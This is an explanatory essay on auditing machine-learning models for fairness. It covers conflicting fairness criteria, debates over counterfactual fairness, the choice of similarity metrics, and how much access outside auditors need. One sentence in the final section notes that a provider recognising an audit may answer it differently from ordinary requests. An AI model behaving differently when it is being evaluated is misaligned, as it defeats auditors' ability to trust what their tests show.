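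Readers can also mistake a dashboard for proof that a system is fair. In early versions of IBM's online demonstration of AIF360, visitors had to choose a dataset, protected attributes and a metric, and even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming. The final version shows five metrics at once, with colours marking the range of values considered fair. This is easier to read, but the colours depend on a tolerance that somebody else chose, and AIF360 gives no confidence interval. It would report the same ratio of 0.67 for the lender and for the smaller bank with 20 applicants in each group, even though the smaller bank's gap could easily be due to chance.

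A good overall result can also hide problems. Ruggieri and colleagues trained a model to predict incomes from American census data, then gave each racial group its own decision threshold. This brought the groups' true positive rates closer together nationally. They warn that such a correction can still make decisions less fair in particular contexts, such as a single state.

Toolkit developers don't claim that their tools can certify a model as fair. Bellamy and colleagues write that their metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness, and IBM advises using AIF360 only for allocation or risk assessment with well-defined protected attributes. People who copy code from a tutorial may never read that advice, so Deng and colleagues suggest putting warnings and checklists in the software. The participants who removed sex from their models did so before opening either toolkit, so the toolkits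 weren't to blame. A toolkit that kept sex in a separate column could have shown them whether a gap remained.

Missing functions are harder to notice than bad results, because a report doesn't show that a causal test was left out. Developers can extend the open-source packages, and an outside researcher offered IBM a new algorithm within days of AIF360's release. A function for causal counterfactuals would be a useful addition, but the user would still have to supply and defend a causal graph.

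## Do the tests reach the same verdict?

A toolkit's report needs to cover several criteria because a model that passes one test may fail another. Some criteria conflict whenever two groups repay or reoffend at different rates. Others imply one another, but under assumptions that an auditor often can't check.

### Predictive values and error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the COMPAS dispute with a short identity. Suppose a model labels some defendants high-risk. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates, and V is its predictive value, the share of high-risk labels that are correct. In a group of N people:

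1. The model correctly labels N · p · TPR reoffenders as high-risk.
2. It wrongly labels N · (1 − p) · FPR other people as high-risk.
3. Since V is the correct share of the labels, the second number divided by the first is (1 − V)/V.

Rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − V)/V] · TPR.

A model with a predictive value of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in each of two 100-person groups can still have different false positive rates. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the model correctly flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the other 50, a false positive rate of 40%. If 30 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 12 of the other 70, a rate of 17%. No model can close this gap while keeping predictive value and true positive rate equal across the groups. Flagging more of the second group's reoffenders at the same predictive value would raise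 its false positive rate, but only to 29% even if the model flagged all of them.

In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. By the identity, that ratio is the product of 1.63 from black defendants' higher base rate, 1.38 from their higher true positive rate and 0.85 from their slightly better predictive value. If COMPAS had had the same true positive rate and predictive value for both groups, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

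The gap matters if judges act on the labels. By Chouldechova's formula, if a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, black defendants with no later arrest would serve 2.6 months longer on average than their white counterparts.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar theorem about scores, which applies before anyone picks a threshold. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, the scores cannot meet three conditions at once. The first is that they are calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that 70% of people who score 0.7 reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too.

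The reason takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of a group's reoffenders and x the average score of its other members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p · y + (1 − p) · x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

If y = 1, then x = 0 and the model is perfect. Otherwise p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y), so two groups with the same x and y must have the same base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. How much this matters to an auditor depends on how large a gap the auditor will tolerate. Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. If the groups' base rates are 50% and 48%, people who don't reoffend average 0.30 and 0.28, a gap many auditors would permit. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, they average 0.30 and 0.13.

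Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. If a lender's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in repayment rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, it approves 50% of the first group and 38% of the second. When repayment rates differ, the lender can satisfy both criteria only by approving applicants who would repay and those who would default at the same rate.

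### When individual fairness gives parity

Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness with L = 1 limits the gap in approval rates between two groups to the earthmover distance between them. For groups of equal size, this is the smallest average distance, under the fair metric, that can be achieved by pairing each member of one group with a different member of the other. The approval chances in each pair can differ by no more than the distance between the two people, and averaging over the pairs gives the limit for the groups.

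If the earthmover distance is 0.03, individual fairness guarantees parity to within 3 percentage points, so an auditor with a tolerance of 5 points doesn't need a separate parity test. Parity does not guarantee individual fairness, since a firm can satisfy parity by interviewing one group's weakest candidates.

If the groups are far apart, requiring both criteria can leave almost nothing for the model to do. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a minority makes up a tenth of the population. In a population of 1,000, 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority have low credit scores, while 10 and 810 have high ones. Suppose the distance is 0 between people in the same credit category and 1 between the categories. The earthmover distance is 0.8, so an individually fair lender could approve the two groups at rates 80 points apart. Let l and h be the approval chances for people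 with low and high scores. Parity then requires

0.9l + 0.1h = 0.1l + 0.9h,

which holds only if l = h. The lender must give everyone the same chance, whatever their credit score.

Real models are rarely such extreme cases, but enforcing a group criterion can still make individual treatment worse. On the Adult data, the method that nearly eliminated the sex gap had the worst loss ratio in the individual fairness test. FlipTest's hiring model equalised hiring rates partly by rewarding long hair. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) found that as developers combine more bias-reduction methods, the share of group metrics within a set threshold rises from 2% to 12% and consistency improves slightly, but the Theil index gets worse. The Theil index, which is related to the generalized entropy index, measures how unevenly errors fall, so its change is weak evidence about whether similar people get similar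 treatment.

*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that whether the tests agree depends on what "similar" means. Suppose a man and a woman have the same test score, which puts her at the 70th percentile of women and him at the 60th percentile of men. A model that achieves parity by using ranks within each sex predicts a higher grade for her. That violates individual fairness if "similar" means the same score, but not if it means the same rank within one's sex.

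### Conflicting measures or conflicting assumptions

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict between individual and group fairness criteria comes from different assumptions about why groups differ, not from opposing principles. Each family of criteria has a version that suits either assumption.

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
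|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people on their recorded features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjust the features for group disadvantage first | Demographic parity |

Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on an admission test by 100 points. It can treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other group, or it can require equal admission rates. Under either policy, a rejected applicant could complain of losing a place to someone with a lower score. Switching from a group measure to an individual one can't answer that complaint, because the complaint is about the adjustment for adversity.

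Binns is right that an auditor can care about both groups and individuals, but two measures in the same row of the table can still lead to different verdicts. Suppose that income determines repayment and that the invented lender, the college's counterpart, attributes group differences to personal choice. In both groups, half of the people it approves would repay, and so would half of those it refuses. Its decisions are therefore equally calibrated for the two groups. Yet it approves high-income northerners and refuses high-income southerners, which violates individual fairness under a metric based on income. Agreeing on the assumptions makes the measures compatible, but the auditor still has to run both.

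### Is counterfactual fairness just parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent. If they are right, an auditor can replace a test that needs a causal model with a comparison of approval rates.

They argued in both directions. To get from counterfactual fairness to parity, let D(a) again be the decision a person would get if their attribute were a. Then

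P(D(a) = 1 | A = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | A = a) = P(D(b) = 1 | A = b).

The first step averages over everyone in group a. Under counterfactual fairness, changing a person's attribute to b would not change their chance of approval, so the group's approval rate would also stay the same. The second step assumes that people's background factors are independent of their group. Under that assumption, if members of a had attribute b, their approval rate would equal that of members of b. The actual approval rates of the two groups are therefore equal.

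The second step fails if there is confounding. If group and postcode both result from where applicants' grandparents settled, the lender is counterfactually fair but violates parity. The same is true of COMPAS scores in the graph that Rho and colleagues used.

Without confounding, a model that violates demographic parity must also violate counterfactual fairness, so auditors can use a parity test to detect violations of counterfactual fairness, though not to rule them out. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for a model of Berkeley's graduate admissions. The overall gap between men and women in that model would count as a violation unless the auditor accepts the choice of department as legitimate and uses a path-specific test.

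For the opposite direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity:

1. Define a new background variable U and set it equal to the prediction.
2. Because of parity, U is independent of group, as the definition of a background variable in their framework requires.
3. Define a second predictor that returns U whatever the person's group.
4. Changing the group leaves U alone, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair. Its predictions are the same as the first one's.

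Ricardo Silva, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) that the first step wrongly treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. Calling the prediction a background variable does not mean that it would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group.

Suppose instead that half of each group lives in the north, so the lender approves 50% of both, and that there is no confounding. The records would look the same whether group had no effect on where anyone lived or every applicant would have lived in the other area as a member of the other group. The lender is counterfactually fair in the first case, but in the second all 200 applicants would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group.

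Silva's counterexample is purely mathematical, but test scores can illustrate it. Suppose each student has two potential scores, one for each group they might have belonged to, and both are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Nobody can observe both scores for the same student, so ρ can't be estimated from data. A school measures how many standard deviations each student is above or below their own group's average, and admits everyone above average. It admits half of each group, so it satisfies parity. If a student one standard deviation above average had belonged to the other group, she would be expected to score ρ standard deviations above that group's average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ = 1, she would still be one standard deviation above average, but if ρ = 0.5, she would have a 28% chance of falling below average and losing her place.

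Parity can imply counterfactual fairness if the two potential scores are perfectly correlated and the model is restricted enough. Silva shows this for linear predictors when a change of group moves everyone's score by the same fixed amount. But perfect correlation alone isn't enough, since a school could satisfy parity by admitting the top half of one group and the bottom half of the other.

Rosenblatt and Witter concede that parity isn't sufficient for counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their theorem lets the analyst invent the model after seeing the predictor, but an auditor can't do that when trying to find out what would have happened to a real applicant. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simple case without confounding. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for this implication in an appendix to their original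 paper, and noted that data could refute the resulting prediction of parity.

Rosenblatt and Witter's experiment on law school data did refute it for one predictor. They compared predicted grades across four groups defined by race and sex. A p-value near zero is strong evidence that the groups' predictions differ.

| Predictor | p-value for equal predictions | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
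| All inputs, including race and sex | below 0.001 | 0.881 |
| Students' errors only | below 0.001 | 0.908 |
| Ranks within each group | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Inferred knowledge only | 0.951 | 0.936 |

The predictor that uses only the students' error terms is counterfactually fair under its own equations, but it failed the parity test because those terms were not independent of group. Either the equations are wrong or there is confounding. A parity test can therefore expose a problem with a causal model, but passing the test doesn't show that the model is right.

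The last two predictors both passed the parity test but ranked a sample of 40 black men very differently, so two models can pass the same test and admit different people. Rosenblatt and Witter consider such unstable rankings a flaw in counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that the law school data are noisy, so predictors that use different information should disagree. He got similarly weak agreement when he applied the rank method to students' true grades and to a regression's predictions.

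### Several criteria on the same models

Few studies compare criteria from different families on the same models, partly because researchers rarely use counterfactual fairness. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for models that classify photographs of faces in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They used an image generator to change features associated with sex, such as facial hair and the jawline, while keeping everything else the same. Human reviewers kept 230 edited photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 144 from another set, LFW. The models predicted whether a person was blond in CelebA or smiling in LFW.

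The table shows how often the edit changed a prediction, and the equalized odds gap between men and women in the original test photographs. Counterfactual pairing trains a model to make the same prediction for a photograph and its edited copy. SenSeI and LASSI are methods for individual fairness.

| Training method | CelebA: predictions changed | CelebA: gap | LFW: predictions changed | LFW: gap |
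|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| Edited copies added to training data | 4.7% | 44.7 points | 12.2% | 7.9 points |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| SenSeI | 8.0% | 52.3 points | 16.1% | 9.2 points |
| LASSI | 9.7% | 31.8 points | not tested | not tested |

All seven fairness-trained models did better than the ordinary ones on the counterfactual measure, but five of the seven did worse on equalized odds. On LFW, the equalized odds results worsened by at most 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The comparison also shows only whether results improved or worsened and sets no threshold for passing, so it doesn't show how often an auditor would pass a model on one test and fail it on the other.

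Jung and colleagues attribute the conflict to attributes such as hair length, which correlates with sex but isn't influenced by it in their causal model. The edits leave hair length alone, so a model can rely on it and still pass the counterfactual test. When they trained models to depend less on such attributes, both measures improved. Someone who thinks social expectations about sex influence hair length would say the edits were incomplete and some of these models were never counterfactually fair.

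Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes an index of disagreement and reports values between 0.99 and 1.14 for two face recognition models, where 0 would mean perfect agreement. This is weak evidence. The "groups" are people whose names start with different letters, and the index compares only accuracy and two error rates. In the paper's example figures, all three metrics rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst served. The formula gives 0.91 for those figures if it treats high accuracy like a high error rate, but 0.02 if accuracy is reversed first. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from how the index treats accuracy.

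### What data can settle

Researchers could measure how often verdicts differ by fixing the tests and tolerances in advance and running the tests on many deployed models. They would also need synthetic data with known causal equations to determine which verdict on counterfactual fairness was correct. For a real lender, historical records might show whether the same events shaped both group membership and where people live, but such evidence would not reveal the correlation between one person's actual and counterfactual scores.

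The criteria also stop conflicting if an auditor evaluates the model in an imagined fair world. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) defines this as a world where protected attributes have no effect on outcomes. Base rates are therefore equal across groups, which is one of Kleinberg and colleagues' two exceptions. A model trained on data from that world satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Leininger and colleagues report that methods for adjusting real mortgage data to approximate such a world also satisfied several criteria at once.

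But this requires deciding which differences to remove. Leininger and colleagues justify equal base rates by assuming that historical discrimination and biased data collection account for all of the difference between groups. Data could show that this assumption is historically false, but not whether a lender ought to disregard a difference that discrimination did cause.

Silva gives the example of a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against her ethnic group. Her business is more likely to fail, so a calibrated model gives her a worse score than it gives an equally able owner from another group. A counterfactually fair model would not, but she might then end up with a debt she can't repay. Better data would make the estimate of that risk more accurate, but it wouldn't determine who should bear the risk. Silva suggests governments or charities could take on some of it, through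 public funds or tax incentives for banks.

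## Who decides which people are comparable?

An auditor can't check whether a lender treats similar people similarly without first deciding who is similar. A test of counterfactual fairness requires a judgement about what else would have changed if an applicant's race or sex had been different. Critics argue that these judgements already settle the question the audit is meant to answer. For example, the invented lender fails an individual fairness test if applicants are compared on income alone, but passes if they are compared on postcode as well.

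### Fleisher's objections to individual fairness

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that treating similar people similarly is not what fairness means. He wants auditors to keep testing for similar treatment, but not to rely on that test alone.

Fleisher's simplest objection is that a model can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. A university that rejects every applicant meets this criterion, but applicants who would have done well there have reason to complain. A defender of the criterion might call the rejections unjust or harmful rather than unfair. Fleisher replies that one influential theory defines justice as fairness, and that a definition of fairness that allows plainly wrong decisions does little to make machine learning more ethical.

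This matters less for an audit that looks only for discrimination. A university that rejects everyone isn't rejecting anyone because of race or sex, and it would also satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that fairness criteria should compare people, and that any failure of individual fairness should yield finite evidence. Two similar applicants with different results would be such evidence, and this university produces no such pair.

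Circularity is a bigger problem for auditors. Fleisher describes two admissions models. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For each model, someone could write a similarity metric under which it passes. To tell the models apart, an auditor must already have judged that one use of race is fair and the other isn't. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the maxim that like cases should be treated alike.

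Fleisher accepts that a metric can still be useful for combining moral judgements that people have already made. An auditor can also use a metric to check whether a firm follows its own stated standard. If the invented lender says that only income matters, but makes opposite decisions on applicants with equal incomes, then its statement is false. The check doesn't establish whether income is the right standard.

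Researchers who learn a metric from human judgements may build the judges' prejudices into it. Averaging over many raters removes random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose two defendants should be 0.1 apart, but raters put them 0.3 apart on average because one is black. Adding raters won't change that average. If the test lets scores differ by as much as the distance (L = 1), a model whose scores for the two differ by 0.25 will pass when it should fail. Ilvento assumes an arbiter free from explicit biases, but the arbiter may still have unconscious ones. Fleisher worries about these and recommends comparing groups as well, because a bias that nobody notices in a single pair can show up in the totals. Comparing groups works best for approval rates, since error rates depend on recorded outcomes that may reflect the same prejudice.

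Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. Let A be an ideal applicant. Fleisher treats the committee's indecision as equal distance from A:

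d(A, Bridget) = d(A, Claire) and d(A, Bridget) = d(A, Claire + 20).

But the extra points clearly improve Claire's application, so

d(A, Claire + 20) < d(A, Claire).

No three numbers satisfy all of this.

The proof fails if indecision doesn't mean equality. The distances could be 0.30 for Bridget, 0.31 for Claire and 0.29 for Claire after the retake, and the committee could be undecided both times because it can't detect a difference of 0.01. This explanation is less plausible if the committee would still be undecided after a gain of 100 points. An auditor can also do without a complete metric by testing only the pairs that people agree are similar, which would exclude Bridget and Claire. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) takes this approach, on the grounds that experts find it much easier to say who is equally deserving than to measure similarity.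 The audit can detect less when they agree on fewer pairs.

### Can anyone change only race?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the counterfactual account of discrimination, in which race caused worse treatment if the person would have fared better had only their race been different. Some critics object that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, instead argues that "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, so measuring a causal effect can't be enough to detect discrimination. She says a theory of discrimination needs an account of the social practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

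Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this to causal graphs. They distinguish what causes a thing from what constitutes it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, whereas hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule, which would no longer be water if it lost one of them. Similarly, if every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism itself would be different, not just one of its effects. They think sex works the same way. More men than women apply to mathematics departments and people associate mathematics with men, and they see both facts as part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman.

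They defend this view with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but her decision isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. That would change if society already steered people with attached earlobes towards some careers and away from others.

The argument has six steps:

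1. A counterfactual test changes a person's race or sex and sorts their other features into effects, which may change with it, and separate facts, which stay the same.
2. This requires modularity, meaning that an analyst can alter one link in the causal model, such as the link from sex to choice of department, without altering the other links or what the variables mean.
3. Discrimination by race or sex is a distinctive wrong because race and sex are social statuses and not just physical traits.
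4. Social practices and expectations partly constitute these statuses, and they include many of the things that causal models treat as effects of race or sex.
5. Altering part of what constitutes a status can change the status itself, so modularity fails for race and sex.
6. Therefore no change of race or sex alone is well defined, and the distinction between direct and indirect effects can't settle whether a decision is discriminatory.

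Step 4 is the most open to dispute, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that fully defending it is beyond the scope of their paper. The earlobe example supports step 3, but it doesn't show which facts belong to a status. Someone could accept the example but still argue that a history of unequal treatment makes sex discrimination worse without being part of what sex is.

Step 5 is more convincing when applied to society as a whole than to one person. A woman can apply to a mathematics department without changing what it means to be a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that individual exceptions are easy to imagine, but deny that they show how the category works in general. Auditors may not need to know how it works in general, because they are often asking whether a particular model would have approved a particular applicant.

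### Signals, courts and graphs

The most practical reply is that an auditor can change a signal of race instead of race itself. For example, an employer reading a résumé responds to the applicant's name, which the auditor can replace. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers in causal inference define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate this effect with disparate treatment. If the two are equivalent, such studies could establish or discredit a discrimination claim in court.

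The constructivist argument affects how to interpret the finding that employers called back more applicants with white names, but it can't undo the finding. Auditors usually worry that a name also signals class, and try to separate class from race. But if assumptions about class are part of what race means socially, separating them removes some of the discrimination the auditor is looking for. The callback finding also doesn't help with the invented lender, whose model receives no signal of group except postcode. Some social scientists treat race as a bundle of components and vary one component at a time. An auditor who did this with the lender's model would find that changing an applicant's postcode reverses every decision, but would still have to decide whether refusing people for their postcode amounts to refusing them for their group.

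Defenders of causal tests can also cite case law. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal account with *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (Phenomenal World, 2019). The central question in that decision is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been equal. In 2020, the Supreme Court held in a case against Comcast that the plaintiff had to prove it would not have lost a legal right but for race. An auditor who wants to predict a court's ruling therefore has good reason to use a counterfactual.

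But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII also forbids decisions in which race or sex was a "motivating factor" alongside others. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require this counterfactual. Keeping everything else equal is also closer to an attribute flip than to Kusner and colleagues' criterion, which lets the effects of race change too. The legal test therefore gives little support to counterfactual fairness as they define it.

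The remaining reply is that a causal graph at least exposes the auditor's assumptions. If a lender's graph marks postcode as a legitimate path, a critic can dispute that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann welcome this openness, but they object that causal graphs can show only causes, and they propose diagrams of what constitutes a status. They don't explain how to use such a diagram to decide whether a system passes or fails, so for now it can inform an argument about what to hold fixed but can't replace the test.

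The two lines of criticism affect different tests.

| Test | Objections to similarity judgements | Objection to changing race alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates by group | Do not apply | Leaves the gap standing, but disputes causal explanations of it |
| Individual fairness | Apply directly | Applies if the metric treats race as separate from other features |
| Attribute flip | Do not apply | Leaves any flips standing, but a lack of flips proves less |
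| Counterfactual and path-specific fairness | Do not apply directly | Applies directly |
| FlipTest | Apply to the cost function | Applies only if the auditor calls the match a counterfactual |
| Name swaps | Do not apply | Leaves the effect of the name standing, but not its reading as the effect of race alone |

Path-specific tests take account of the ways race shapes a person's life. But a second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that they still switch race at the top of a causal diagram and follow the consequences.

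### Asking people who is similar

Dwork and colleagues hoped that society would agree on a metric, and several studies have tested how much people agree. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten annotators judge whether the defendants were similar in 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data, using profile cards that omitted race. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for one population and 0.51 for the other. If the annotators called half the pairs similar, these values would mean that two annotators agreed on about three quarters of pairs on average.

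Shah then asked 30 black and 30 white respondents how large a gap in risk scores between similar defendants was acceptable. Across 12,000 judgements, black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and white respondents 50%. Each panel judged only defendants of its own race, so the difference could come from the defendants rather than the communities. On one of Shah's two measures of tolerance, the confidence interval for the difference between the panels also included zero.

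Disagreement about which people are comparable can change the model considerably. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asked which pairs should get equal predictions. Together they chose 1,432 pairs, two thirds of the total. The researchers then trained a separate model to respect each student's choices. Among students who had chosen about 16 pairs, the models' error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points, so it mattered which pairs a student chose as well as how many. The paper warns against basing policy on these results, because the students were not people affected by COMPAS.

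People agree more when the cases are nearly identical. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), nine workers judged each of 720 pairs of online comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned. The workers said it was unfair to treat the two comments differently in 83% to 86% of their answers, depending on how the researchers had generated the pairs. Answers were less consistent for harder cases. The researchers picked 500 other pairs that one worker had said to treat alike but that a model had rated as doubtful, and asked two more workers about each. The majority reversed the first answer for 47% of them.

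In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) gave 1,500 especially contentious pairs from the same project to 1,000 people. The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.56 times as high for people without a high school education as for graduates. If graduates accepted it in 30% of their answers, the less educated group would accept it in about 19%. Age and politics also mattered, though the paper's table and text give opposite directions for the age effect. The raters' own race made no significant difference to their personal judgements. A panel's composition can therefore affect the metric even if the panel is racially balanced.

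Surveys can also fail to settle which demographic features matter when comparing people. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people 14 pairs of defendants with similar criminal histories, one predicted to be low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw race, sex or age. Participants judged the difference in predictions fair in 54% to 58% of their answers in every condition, with no significant differences between conditions. With about 800 ratings per condition, the study would have missed a true difference of 5 percentage points about half the time.

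Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a metric should ignore race but include age and sex. The ratings can't support that distinction, because they gave the same null result for all three. The distinction comes from legal and moral arguments, such as the stricter scrutiny that American courts give to racial classifications. On a separate question, 6% of participants wanted risk models to use race, 17.5% sex and 35.5% age, so support varied but a majority was against using each. In most answers, participants accepted opposite predictions for people whom the researchers' similarity function had scored as highly similar, so they may have judged similarity differently from the function.

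Even an agreed standard can be easy to satisfy. In one of Shah's experiments, 22% of pairs of similar people had score gaps larger than respondents would tolerate. Shah then moved every score 90% of the way towards 0.5, which brought every gap in the sampled pairs within the tolerance but changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Comparing people only within their own community is riskier still, because a model would pass even if it gave everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1.

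### What better evidence could settle

Better studies could measure the bias that Fleisher fears. Researchers could show different raters the same two records with the race labels swapped, and see whether this changes how similar they judge the records to be. They could also give identical pairs to raters from different groups, include people the decisions affect, and repeat the questions later to see how many answers stay the same.

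Even then, somebody must decide how to combine the raters' answers, just as somebody must decide whether a lender may use a predictor that discrimination helped to create. *Human-Guided Fair Classification* mentions taking a majority vote or requiring equal treatment whenever at least one person thinks it necessary. If each of nine raters independently had a 15% chance of demanding equal treatment for a pair, the majority rule would require it for fewer than 1% of pairs, and the one-person rule would require it for 77%. Shah calls reconciling conflicting community standards "a normative choice".

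Legislators or regulators could make some of these choices for auditors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American statute or regulation has yet put individual fairness into practice, so whoever commissions an audit can choose the metric.

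## What can an outside auditor find out?

An auditor can do little with even an agreed metric if they lack the data or access to apply it. Outsiders such as journalists usually have only the data and access that any customer has.

### The access each test needs

| Test | Least access needed | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, subgroup searches | Decision records | Each person's group |
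| Error rates, predictive values | Decision records | Group and true outcomes |
| Consistency between neighbours | Decision records with inputs | A measure of distance |
| Attribute flips, name swaps | Queries | Realistic inputs to vary |
| FlipTest | Queries | A sample with each person's group |
| Counterfactual fairness | Queries | A causal model and data to fit it |
| Gradient search for individual unfairness | Gradients | A fair metric and true outcomes |
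| Proof that no discriminatory pair exists | The model's parameters | The permitted range of each input |
| Effect of doubtful training labels | Full access, with training data | Computing power to retrain the model |

Access to a model doesn't include data about the people who applied. An auditor who could read every parameter of the invented lender's model would see that it approves northerners, but could not calculate approval rates for groups A and B without knowing who applied.

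### The case against relying on queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor query the model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters, internal activations and gradients, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

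A major objection to black-box audits is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. The results also depend partly on which queries the auditor thought to try. An auditor with direct access to the model's gradients does not need to estimate them through many queries.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to users' politics. A long list of neutral answers is weak evidence that it doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. An auditor could use the same method to look for traces of race in a hiring model.

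Most of their evidence comes from attacks on image classifiers and attempts to get harmful text from language models, so it may not carry over fully to fairness audits. In the searches for inputs where changing a protected attribute flips the decision, one generator that only queried the model did almost as well as one that used gradients. However, access to a network's weights helped to find rare flips, and it is needed to prove that there are none. An auditor who only wants to know how often decisions flip among real applicants can estimate that from a random sample, without seeing inside the model.

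Looking for group membership in the activations could also mislead an auditor. In the lender's case, a classifier could recover only postcode, which predicts group correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That looks like only a little information about group, yet the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points.

The argument for outside-the-box access is stronger. The lender's parameters would show that its model relies on postcode, but not whether managers chose postcode to keep group B out, which design documents and emails might show. Casper and colleagues add that knowing who produced the training data can suggest which biases an auditor should look for, and that internal test results help auditors avoid repeating work.

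Firms worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors could run any procedure on a model without copying its parameters. They say making one both flexible and secure is an open research problem. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the firm, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, or under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

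### Testing without the provider's help

While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code alone reveals little about a trained model, because the model's behaviour depends on its parameters, but a regulator could ask for both the code and the parameters.

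*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues more modestly that queries are the minimum an informative audit needs. Queries let an auditor examine the system itself rather than rely only on the firm's description of it. They work on any kind of model and let an auditor test situations before those arise in practice. AI systems also suit this approach because an auditor can query them repeatedly.

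Some audits require only the access that any customer can buy. For example, an auditor can send a language model pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. The provider can't choose the sample or hold back the results, and the auditor can repeat the test after every update.

This independence has limits. A bank is unlikely to process thousands of invented loan applications from a stranger. Testing a language model directly leaves out the instructions, filters and cut-offs that an employer adds. A provider that recognises an audit may answer it differently from ordinary requests.

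### Choosing queries well

Queries cost money, and providers may limit how many an auditor can make. If approval rates are near 50%, an auditor who samples at random needs about 4,800 people from each of two groups to estimate the gap between their approval rates to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving that margin of error requires four times as many people.

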